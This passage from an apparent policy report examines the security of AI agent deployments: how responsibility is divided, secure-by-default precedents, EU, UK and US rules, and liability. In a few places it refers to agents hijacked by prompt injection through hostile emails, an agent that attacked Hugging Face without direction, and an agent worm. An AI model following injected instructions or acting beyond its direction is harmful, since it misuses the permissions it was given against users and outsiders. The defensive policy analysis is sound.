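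Such misunderstandings seem to occur. CoSAI says that after a typical failure, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. Pik describes a team that found 14 connectors attached to its agents. Three had changed in the previous week without anyone reviewing them, and one had gained a new ability since the team approved it. CoSAI is promoting its framework, and Pik is promoting a product. Neither source measures how often a clearer division of tasks would have prevented harm.

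Voluntary models could also help outsiders later, if courts and auditors use them as a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company. Varian's analysis suggests such a standard is especially useful when several firms must all be careful. CoSAI already says application developers should limit an agent's memory and searches to the minimum data its task needs. A court could measure a connector that reads an entire database against that guidance.

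The records these models call for could help an injured person prove what happened. CoSAI asks companies with highly independent agents to keep complete logs of their actions, review permissions regularly and test the stop switch at least monthly. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, summarises a similar request from two industry coalitions for logs that let an organisation reconstruct a failure and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. Without such records, an outsider might be unable to show which company's permission allowed the leak.

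This prospect could change the retailer's decision before anyone sues. If neglecting the two limits would add more than £808 a year to its expected costs, through lawsuits, failed audits or lost contracts, the retailer would do better to adopt them. But this depends on outsiders being able to trace the harm, and on courts or auditors taking CoSAI's voluntary framework seriously. Companies could also use the framework to defend themselves. The retailer might cite it to argue that the software firm was accountable for the connector, while the firm argued that the retailer had approved the access.

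An outsider harmed by an AI agent may be helped more by having a single company liable for the harm than by a precise division of security tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner role comes closest to this. The outsider would not have to work out whether the owner or a supplier was at fault, and the owner could still recover money from a careless supplier under their contract. But the Alliance can only recommend that companies accept this role. A legislature or court would have to make it a legal duty to outsiders.

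## What changed when cloud and device makers stopped relying on customers?

Long before AI agents, cloud companies and device makers left customers to switch on important safeguards, and many customers never did. Some of these companies eventually changed their products instead of continuing to tell customers to turn the safeguards on. Their experience suggests what might happen if agent platforms did the same. It also shows that the results depend heavily on whether a safeguard protects the customer or somebody else.

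### Files left open to the public

S3 is a storage service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Customers keep files in containers called buckets, and in 2017 Deep Root Analytics exposed voter records stored in one. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets have always been private by default, so the customers behind such leaks had changed a setting, perhaps without understanding what it did.

S3 buckets were already private by default, so AWS made that default harder to undo. In 2018 it introduced Block Public Access, a switch that overrides other settings. If a customer tries to make a bucket public while the block is on, S3 returns an error. The customer must first remove the block and then grant public access.

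At first this protection was automatic only for buckets created through the S3 web console. Companies often create buckets with programs instead, and those buckets came without the block. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced on 13 December 2022 that every new bucket would have the block, however the customer created the bucket. AWS began the change on 5 April 2023 and finished it in all regions by the end of that month (AWS, 2023). Existing buckets kept their old settings.

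The block doesn't inconvenience most customers since, according to AWS, most applications don't need public files. A company that wants to publish files from a bucket has to take one extra step, once. The block easily passes Herley's test of whether a precaution is worth the trouble.

It is less clear how many leaks the change prevented. AWS's announcements do not give the number of exposed buckets before or after it. Leaks that take two changes to cause should be rarer than leaks that take one, but fewer headlines about open buckets could also mean customers had learned from earlier leaks or journalists had lost interest.

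### A second check at login

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data. Until recently, its customers could let staff sign in with only a password. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was optional.

In 2024 criminals tried to log in to Snowflake accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from people's computers. CyberScoop reports that some of the passwords were several years old and that the attackers had not broken into Snowflake itself. According to CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*, Snowflake and the incident-response firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that might have lost data. Ticketmaster and Santander were reportedly among the victims. None of the affected accounts had multi-factor login, and Mandiant named its absence as one of three main reasons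 for the thefts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*.

Under the usual division of responsibility, this was the customers' mistake, and the thieves tried to extort money from many of them. But the people whose details were stolen had no say in how anyone logged in to Snowflake.

Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for password sign-ins in new accounts from October 2024, and promised to block password-only sign-ins altogether by November 2025. It missed that deadline, and its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out a slower schedule. Staff who used the web interface had to adopt multi-factor login between September 2025 and January 2026. New users of other tools followed from May 2026, and everyone else between August and October. Snowflake had planned to finish in August but added two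 months after customers said the stages were too complicated.

The last stage also covered programs that signed in with passwords, and programs are harder to change than people's habits. A provider that imposes a safeguard late has to deal with everything its customers have already built without it. Keboola, a data company that relies on Snowflake, warned its customers in a notice titled *Action Required* to check for connections that used a password, because these might stop working.

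Microsoft has published better evidence on how customers respond. It began offering organisations stronger login protection in 2014 and promoted it heavily, but by the most optimistic measure only about 9% of organisations' users ever encountered a multi-factor check (Weinert, 2020, *Introducing security defaults*). Weinert observes that small businesses and individual developers mostly want to get their email or application working, and don't look at security settings until someone hacks them.

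Microsoft then began to give newly created organisations a package of settings called security defaults, already switched on. It makes everyone register for multi-factor login, requires a second proof of identity mainly when someone uses a new device or application, and blocks older sign-in methods that don't support multi-factor login. By January 2020 Microsoft had turned the package on for more than 60,000 new organisations, and over 5,000 others had chosen it. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more flexible controls.

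This is good evidence that a default changed behaviour. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts users and the other counts organisations, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. The package also had little effect on what customers could do, so they had little reason to remove it.

Microsoft's evidence on break-ins is weaker. Microsoft's *3 priorities for adopting proactive identity and access security in 2025* reports that organisations that keep security defaults have 80% fewer compromised accounts than unprotected ones. Many of the organisations with the defaults did not choose them, so the gap does not simply reflect how careful each firm is. But Microsoft did not assign the defaults at random, and the unprotected organisations may be older or more neglected in other ways.

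Microsoft (2023) also reports that more than 99.9% of compromised accounts lacked multi-factor login. The share is that high partly because most accounts lacked it anyway. If 9% of accounts had used it and it had offered no protection, about 91% of compromised accounts would still have lacked it. At that level of use, a share of 99.9% would mean that attackers broke into protected accounts at about a hundredth of the rate for others. The calculation mixes figures from different years, but it suggests a large effect.

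Customers also tolerated compulsory checks better than a company might fear. Microsoft had set minimum security standards for its consumer accounts, such as those for Xbox, several years earlier. Weinert reports that between 2014 and 2019, being able to challenge risky logins cut the rate of compromise to about a sixth of its earlier level, while the share of accounts Microsoft retained rose by more than 10%.

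An organisation is usually the first to suffer when someone breaks into its accounts, so Microsoft's package mostly corrected a mistake that harmed the customers who made it, as when the retailer forgot to cap refunds.

### Factory passwords

The owners of the cameras and recorders that criminals took over for the 2016 Mirai attack had much less to lose. They could often have changed the factory password, but they would have had to know that it mattered and find the right menu, and strangers would have received most of the benefit.

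Britain put the duty on manufacturers rather than customers. Since 29 April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to give each device its own password or let the user set one. An owner may have to read a password from a label, which takes little effort.

The rule removes the weakness that Mirai exploited, since criminals cannot enter thousands of devices with a short list of factory passwords if every device has a different one. It is much harder to tell whether the rule has reduced attacks. It does not change devices that people already owned, and attackers can still use devices anywhere in the world against a British company or break into devices through software flaws. The case for the ban is therefore based on how Mirai worked rather than on a measured fall in infections.

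*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission sued the manufacturer D-Link over the poor security of home networking equipment it had sold. A judge dismissed claims because the agency had not shown enough harm to consumers. That test is a poor fit for these devices because their insecurity mainly harms people who never bought one.

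### Filters that protect everyone else

The purest example of a safeguard that helps other people comes from internet traffic. Computers send data in small packets, each labelled with the sender's address, which the sender can forge. In one common attack, a criminal sends short requests to many servers under the victim's address. The servers send much longer replies to the victim, overwhelming the victim's connection.

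The company that runs a network can prevent this by discarding outgoing packets whose source address does not belong there. This practice, called source address validation, had been recommended for nearly 20 years by 2019. It stops a network's own users from forging addresses but does not protect that network from forged traffic sent by others. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the operator bears the cost while the rest of the internet gets the benefit. One of them, Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology, also worked on the experiment described below.

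Researchers can sometimes detect from outside a network that it lacks such filters, but confirming from there that it has them is much harder. Luckie and colleagues therefore run Spoofer, a project in which volunteers install a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network does not filter them. The table combines their results with the November 2026 figures in *State of IP Spoofing* by CAIDA, the research centre that hosts Spoofer. IPv4 is the older system of internet addresses, and IPv6 is the newer one.

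| Share of tested networks that let out some forged packets | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| IPv6 | No figure | 32.1% | 29.0% |

The IPv4 figures cover only tests from computers that were not behind an address-rewriting router. Counting small blocks of addresses instead of whole networks gives a slightly better trend, from 18.3% in 2006 to 14.9% in 2019 and 15.3% in 2026. The volunteers and the networks they tested changed over time, so small changes in the figures mean little. But after two decades of advice, about a quarter of the tested networks still let some forged packets out.

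Other methods also suggest little progress. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of the IPv4 networks it could measure had no outgoing filters. That figure is probably too high, because one of the paper's methods can detect only networks that fail to filter. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found in 84 sets of measurements that a growing number of networks pass on packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Those measurements do not show whether the same networks would block other forged addresses.

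Incentives don't explain all of this, because operators also neglect a filter that protects their own networks. Networks can block incoming packets with forged internal addresses, which machines that trust others on the same network might otherwise accept. In the year to August 2019, 67% of the IPv4 networks that Luckie and colleagues tested failed to block these packets in at least one place, a larger share than failed to filter outgoing packets. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that 67% of a much larger group of networks had no such filters at all. Much of the neglect must therefore come from a lack of time, skill or attention.

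Operators also worry about blocking legitimate traffic. For example, a customer connected to two internet providers may send packets through one from addresses that it announces through the other, and a strict filter would discard those packets. A looser filter would be safe for networks with only one provider, but of the 438 such networks for which Luckie and colleagues had tests, 21.5% still let out some forged packets.

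Some operators have publicly promised to filter forged packets. Luckie and colleagues found that networks in a voluntary scheme called MANRS did no better than others. In ordinary tests, 25% of members let out forged packets, compared with 22% of all networks. Wang and colleagues found at least partial filtering in 29% of member networks and 20% of the rest. Even if the newer result is right, the difference may arise because careful operators are more likely to join.

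Luckie and colleagues conclude that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. Home routers offer some indirect support for this. Many replace the sender's address on outgoing packets so that several devices can share one connection, which usually also stops forgeries. Forged packets escaped from 6.4% of the address blocks tested behind such routers and from 14.9% of those tested without one. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the routers provided this protection whether or not their owners cared about protecting strangers.

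### Warnings and quarantine

Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, with no visible effect on outgoing filters. In April 2018 they began naming such networks each month on public mailing lists for operators. Repairs then rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month, which suggested that operators responded more to embarrassment than to private advice.

A later experiment cast doubt on that conclusion. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, identified 2,320 operators with unfiltered networks and randomly assigned them to receive different kinds of warning or none. The warnings came by private email, through national cybersecurity teams or through public mailing lists, and some compared the operator with its peers or appealed to its sense of reciprocity.

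About 32% of operators fixed the problem, whether they received a plain warning or no warning. The other messages did no better. Public mailing lists seemed to help slightly in Brazil, but with so many comparisons this could easily have happened by chance. Some apparent repairs may have been faulty devices that went offline, although this would have affected every group in the same way. The earlier rise in repairs might therefore have happened without the public lists.

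The warnings mostly reached the right people. In a follow-up survey, operators said they lacked the time and technical expertise to add filters, and about half of those who answered said they planned to add them eventually. One would expect this when the work is tedious and its benefits go to others.

Internet providers have had more success with their own customers. Lone and colleagues describe a study by Cetin and others of customers whose devices attackers could use to flood third parties with traffic. The providers notified these customers and quarantined them by restricting their internet connections. About 87% fixed their devices, although the devices posed no danger to them and they could easily have left quarantine without fixing anything.

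Quarantine may not account for the full 87%, because a third of the operators in the filtering experiment fixed their networks without any prompting, and some quarantined customers might have done the same. Still, 87% is a very high rate for a problem that harms only other people. Quarantine gives owners an immediate reason to act because it disrupts their own internet use.

Warnings alone can work. Lone and colleagues also describe a campaign that led to repairs on 92% of the network time servers that attackers could use to multiply traffic. Disabling one risky function on a server is probably easier than filtering a whole network. In another study, 76% of websites breaking European privacy law complied after a posted letter, compared with 34% after an email. The sites' owners had a legal duty, and a letter may have made enforcement seem more likely.

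Like these internet providers, a platform that hosts agents could suspend a hijacked agent's access until the deployer repaired the agent. Salesforce and Salesloft did something similar when they cut off Drift by revoking its tokens. But the platform would need its own reason to do so, because a deployer whose support desk stops working may switch to another platform.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

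For most storage buckets, one setting is clearly safe and has no downside for the owner. But an agent is useful because of what it can access. If the kitchen retailer's support agent came with no access to orders, email or refunds, the retailer would have to loosen the settings before the agent could answer its first customer, and a hurried employee might remove every restriction at once.

A stricter default can therefore protect fewer people. In a hypothetical example, if a strict package prevented 90% of the harm from hijacked agents but only 20% of deployers kept it, it would prevent 18% of the total harm, assuming the others had no protection. If a milder package prevented only 50% of the harm but 90% of deployers kept it, it would prevent 45% of the total. Many people overrode OpenClaw's local-only default, which suggests that this problem is real.

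A default can nevertheless protect outsiders even if the deployer gains nothing from it. A deployer will tend to keep a safeguard when:

nuisance of keeping it − own benefit < effort of switching it off

This condition leaves out outsiders' losses, but it also leaves out the cost of setting up the safeguard. In the invented example from earlier, blocking unneeded connections would cost the retailer £500 a year and save it only £32, so the retailer would not buy the block. If the platform supplied and maintained the block, and the agent never needed the blocked connections, the retailer would have no reason to spend even ten minutes removing it. Other people would then avoid £9,600 a year in expected losses.

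The same condition may explain why Modal's safe default did not help. If the customer wanted strangers to use its service, a login would have been a constant nuisance.

Several agent settings could protect users by default, as the block on public buckets does. Vercel could hide stored secrets unless a customer chose otherwise, and connectors could require visitors to log in. OpenClaw could turn on the sandbox that stopped the experimental worm. The sandbox might be too restrictive for some work, so OpenClaw's makers would need to find out how many users leave it on, as Microsoft did with security defaults.

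For access that an agent needs, the S3 block's separate setting for each bucket may be more useful than its strictness. A customer can publish one bucket without opening the rest. An agent platform could similarly require deployers to approve one destination or one kind of record at a time. The retailer could then let its agent read orders without exposing supplier contracts. This depends on platforms offering permissions this narrow, which many still do not.

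Login protection is harder to transfer to agents, because an agent working unattended cannot confirm a sign-in on a phone as a person can. For this reason, Snowflake treats programs separately. It requires a second check from people who use passwords, while programs must stop using passwords and prove their identity another way, in some cases without any stored secret that a thief could copy.

Larsen and colleagues found that tokens had been stolen at Drift. Multi-factor login for the customers' staff would not have stopped the thieves, because a token works without a new login. Microsoft also warns that basic login protection is not enough against token theft. Shorter token lifetimes and limits on where a token works would address the problem more directly.

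The older defaults also never had to protect against prompt injection. Storing hostile text in a private bucket doesn't make the bucket public, but an agent that reads a hostile email can misuse its permissions even if they were chosen perfectly.

Agents have one advantage over the older technologies: most deployments are recent. AWS took about five years to extend its block from the web console to every new bucket, and Britain's password rule arrived more than seven years after Mirai. Both left existing customers or devices as they were. An agent platform that changes its defaults now would leave fewer old deployments on the unsafe setting, and fewer customers would have built their business around it.

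## Which secure-by-default duties now exist, and do they reach AI agents?

A product is secure by default if it arrives in a safe configuration that the customer must deliberately loosen. Agent platforms can adopt safer defaults voluntarily, as AWS and Microsoft did, or legislatures can require them. European Union law will require many products to be secure by default from December 2027. Britain bans shared factory passwords on consumer devices, but for AI agents both Britain and the United States rely mainly on voluntary guidance.

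Whether a rule covers the kitchen retailer's support agent depends partly on how the retailer obtained the agent. The retailer could buy and install a software firm's program, subscribe to an agent the firm hosts, or build its own from a rented model and a few connectors.

### Products sold in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. The Act, as quoted by the legal information service DataGuidance, defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even free of charge.

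An annex to the Act, reprinted in *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and "with a secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The annex also requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks, a duty that addresses attacks like Mirai.

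The annex does not define a secure default for an agent. A connector that lets strangers run commands without logging in would presumably not qualify. A connector that requests read access to a whole customer database is harder to judge, because some customers may need that much access.

The secure-by-default requirement applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect their products' security, with an early warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty alone would not have made Cline answer Khan's first messages, because nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness then. National authorities can fine manufacturers and order them to recall or withdraw dangerous products, although small firms do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

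A commercial agent program that the retailer installs on its own computers clearly falls under the Act, but a hosted agent often does not. The Act covers remote processing only if the product's manufacturer developed it or had it developed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Other cloud services fall under a separate EU law, NIS2, which applies to operators.

Whether the Act covers an agent can depend, oddly, on how customers reach it. Suppose a retailer builds a support agent into a shopping app that customers download. The retailer would probably count as the app's manufacturer, and the agent would count as part of the product. If the same agent only answered email, the Act would not apply to it, because the retailer would not be supplying a product.

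The Act also leaves out open-source software that its makers do not monetise. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. Whether OpenClaw's makers would have to turn on its sandbox by default may therefore depend on whether they earn money from it. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would be responsible for the whole product's security.

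### High-risk uses of AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity requirement that high-risk AI systems resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses, including through inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. This plausibly covers prompt injection. Article 26 requires deployers of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

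Neither article will cover most business agents, because their uses are not high-risk. National Law Review, a legal news site, lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but not one that answers customers' product questions. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed that category to exclude systems that serve only to assist users, automate work or make a service more efficient.

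The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The delay arose partly because technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

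The AI Act reaches further than the Cyber Resilience Act for high-risk uses. Its article on scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "putting into service" AI systems as well as those selling them. The Act defines that phrase to include supplying a system for one's own use. A company that builds its own agent to screen job applicants will therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

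The Act also has rules for companies that supply general-purpose models, but these concern the model rather than the permissions that a retailer gives its agent. Every deployer, whatever its agent does, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this from a duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, partly because of the burden on small firms. Training might help a manager recognise an overly broad permission, but the rule does not require the manager to refuse it.

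### Rules for operators

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important organisations. It generally covers organisations with 50 or more employees in listed sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and postal services. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and national authorities enforce it through inspections and fines.

These organisations must manage risks to their systems, including risks from their direct suppliers. A hospital that connects an agent to its appointment system, for example, should examine the security of the agent's maker. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows buyers and national governments to set stricter requirements for the products these organisations use than the Act sets for products in general.

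NIS2 requires organisations to limit the effects of incidents on their customers and on other services, so a threat model that covers only harm to the organisation itself would not satisfy it. Cloud service providers such as Salesloft and Vercel would be in scope if they were large enough and served customers in the EU. A large courier company would also be in scope. But an online shop that sells only its own stock of kettles does not appear to belong to any of the sectors listed in NIS2, however many people it employs.

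Data-protection law applies to the retailer whatever its size or sector. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk to the people it describes. By default, they may use only the data that each purpose requires. The regulation has applied since May 2018, and Britain has kept it in its own law. The retailer would struggle to justify giving an agent access to every customer's record to answer one question about a blender.

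### Voluntary guidance in Britain and the United States

Britain's government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, and its audience includes ordinary businesses that put AI into their own systems, so it covers the retailer's self-built agent. It advises these businesses to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The standards body ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223. Neither document is legally binding by itself, although a customer could require a supplier to follow the standard.

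In the United States, NIST opened a public consultation on 8 January with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted and reviewed over 80 substantive comments. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several said an agent needs at least one fixed control outside the model, such as the cap inside the retailer's payment service. Trade associations asked NIST to keep its guidance voluntary.

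The consultation has so far produced analysis rather than rules. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, reported wide agreement that security concerns were holding back the use of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. On 9 November NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

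*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers of such agents. The document focuses on agents that take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed. The agent that attacked Hugging Face fits that description, but the retailer's agent does not if it obeyed a hostile email.

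One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance still leaves victims exposed. The practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot rely on the operator to follow them.

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies, two of them American, is more useful to an ordinary deployer. It covers permissions, credentials and suppliers, but it too is only advice.

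The most prominent American commitments cover a few companies. In September 2026 the White House reached an AI safety accord with leading developers. At a December meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Even if all six companies meet every deadline, the retailer will have no new duty to limit its agent.

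### The firm that builds its own agent

The table shows which of these measures would apply to the retailer's email agent, depending on whether the retailer subscribes to it or builds it.

| Measure | Hosted agent | Self-built agent | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it is part of a product | Purchased components may be covered, but not the agent | Reporting since September 2026; secure defaults from December 2027 |
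| AI Act's high-risk rules | No, because the use is not high-risk | No, for the same reason | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIS2 | Binds the host if it is large enough | Does not bind the retailer | National laws due by October 2024 |
| Data-protection law | Covers personal data | Covers personal data | Since May 2018 |
| British AI code | Voluntary | Voluntary | Since January 2025 |
| US agency guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Now |
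| White House accord | Does not bind the retailer | Does not bind the retailer | First deadlines in December 2026 |

Product law applies to companies that sell products, and infrastructure law applies to large or critical operators, so a retailer that assembles an agent for its own use may not be covered by either. It could give the agent a mailbox with broad permissions and unrestricted internet access without breaking the Cyber Resilience Act, even if every component it bought came with safe settings.

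Data-protection law already gives the retailer a reason to restrict customer lookups, which narrows the legal gap. In the invented example from earlier, restricting lookups also paid for itself, while limiting replies and blocking unneeded connections did not. Those two measures don't mainly concern personal data, so the legal gap is widest for the measures the retailer has the least financial reason to adopt.

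The Modal customer may have been in a similar position. We cannot say which laws applied without knowing where it operated, but none of those described here seems aimed at a small operator whose machine an attacker uses against others.

### Why start with providers and platforms?

One change by a platform can protect all its customers, including those who would never have read the guidance. A legislature could also close the gap by regulating every deployer, but there are far more deployers than platforms. Many are small firms without security staff, and an inspector could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

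Suppose 1,000 retailers like the one in the example use the same platform. If each bought its own block on unneeded connections for £500 a year, together they would spend £500,000 a year. The platform might supply the same block to all of them for far less. Even if a fifth of the retailers switched it off, the block would still prevent about £7.7 million a year in expected losses, nearly all of which would have fallen on other people. The main argument for a legal duty is that the platform would bear few of those losses itself, so it has little reason to build the block voluntarily.

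It is not always obvious which company should have the duty. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the responses to NIST came from model providers, cloud platforms, identity services, monitoring firms and makers of sandboxes, and that no single layer dominated. The most sensible rule would probably assign each duty to the company that controls the relevant part of the system. The company that hosts the agent's machine can restrict outgoing connections, and the service that holds the customer records can offer narrower permissions. A model provider can do neither if it only supplies text through an interface.

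Any such duty would also have drawbacks. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that compliance is harder for smaller firms to afford, and that a standard built around one design favours companies that already use it. ACT, a trade group for app developers, warned NIST against assuming that every developer has the resources of a large cloud company. Regulating platforms would spare small deployers much of the work, but a three-person firm that makes connectors would still have to pay for assessments and documentation. The EU plans simplified paperwork for small manufacturers, and it justified the delay to the AI Act partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

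Rules can also make agents less useful. The trade group CCIA (2026) told NIST that rules written for one kind of AI could do harm in another setting, and noted that agents can find serious security flaws quickly. An agent that tests a client's network needs to connect to unfamiliar machines, which a support agent's default should prevent. Unlike a flat ban, a default can accommodate both agents if customers can change it for one agent at a time.

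But customers can switch off a changeable default, as Modal's customer did. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates a product's condition on arrival and does not generally oblige the buyer to keep it that way. A duty on platforms would therefore be most effective for deployers who never think about the setting and least effective for those who want the dangerous configuration.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

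A badly placed rule can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator first brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to a final level β₁. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share.

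In the simplest version, the creator's profit is:

δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

The specialist's profit is:

(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the creator's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for the creator and the specialist, respectively. Costs rise with the square of effort, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. Without regulation, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ units of safety, regardless of how much the creator provided.

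Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each then contributes 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. If the creator contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the creator would lose half its revenue, so the creator has a good reason to contribute.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a final safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the companies already reach. The creator then knows that if it does nothing, the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist can barely afford to comply, so the creator stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

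The table gives the results of the model's formulas for several rules, with the revenue still split equally.

| Rule | Creator's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
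| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Creator must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety much more than one of 0.49, because the specialist stops as soon as it complies. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, since the creator earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum of 0.5 or above cannot reduce safety, because it is at least as high as the level the companies would have chosen themselves, but the specialist still does nearly all the work.

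Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. In computer simulations, they also found backfiring when companies invest in both performance and safety.

Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. In the last row of the table, final safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without regulation. Both would have liked to promise this much effort, but the specialist would have been tempted to do less once the creator had invested. A rule makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

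The closest parallel for agents would be a law that required deployers to meet a modest security standard but placed no duties on model providers or platforms. A provider might then spend less on training its model to resist prompt injection and leave its customers to buy filters. The EU's AI Act makes this less likely because it puts duties on both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the outcome would still depend on how demanding each duty was.

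The model also assumes that the specialist has to comply and that everyone can observe how safe the product is, neither of which is true of agents today. A weak rule also does not backfire in the October 2026 model of competing firms described earlier. Firms in that model already make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so the rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

Whether customers pay for a safeguard matters even more, because a weak rule can backfire only if companies were already investing in safety because it brought them revenue. That reasonably describes work on a model's resistance to prompt injection, which buyers want for their own protection, but not work on blocking connections to strangers' machines, for which few customers would pay extra. A weak rule requiring such blocking might achieve little, but it would displace almost no existing effort.

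## Can liability, insurance or platform rules make deployers bear the cost?

In the invented example, restricting replies and blocking unneeded connections would each cost the kitchen retailer £500 a year, and together would save it only £192. No law clearly requires it to do either, but it might do both if it expected to pay for some of the harm they prevent. If it had to pay just 5% of other people's losses, each limit would save it slightly more than the limit costs.

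For example, the retailer would pay that 5% of others' losses if one victim in five traced the harm to it, half of those sued, and half of those who sued won full compensation. It would also pay its lawyers' fees. A fairly weak liability rule could therefore be enough to make cheap safeguards worthwhile, provided the chance of a successful claim isn't close to zero.

### Placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

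The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that could have prevented the loss at the least expense, known as the cheapest cost avoider, pay for it. A court doesn't need to know the best precaution, because a party that expects to pay will work it out.

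The company that stored a stolen credential could often have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose Salesloft could have kept Drift's tokens in a separate, better-guarded system for £200,000 a year, while each of 700 customers would have had to spend £2,000 a year watching for suspicious exports. The customers' precautions would cost £1.4 million a year in total and probably work less well. Making Salesloft pay for the theft would give it a reason to protect the tokens.

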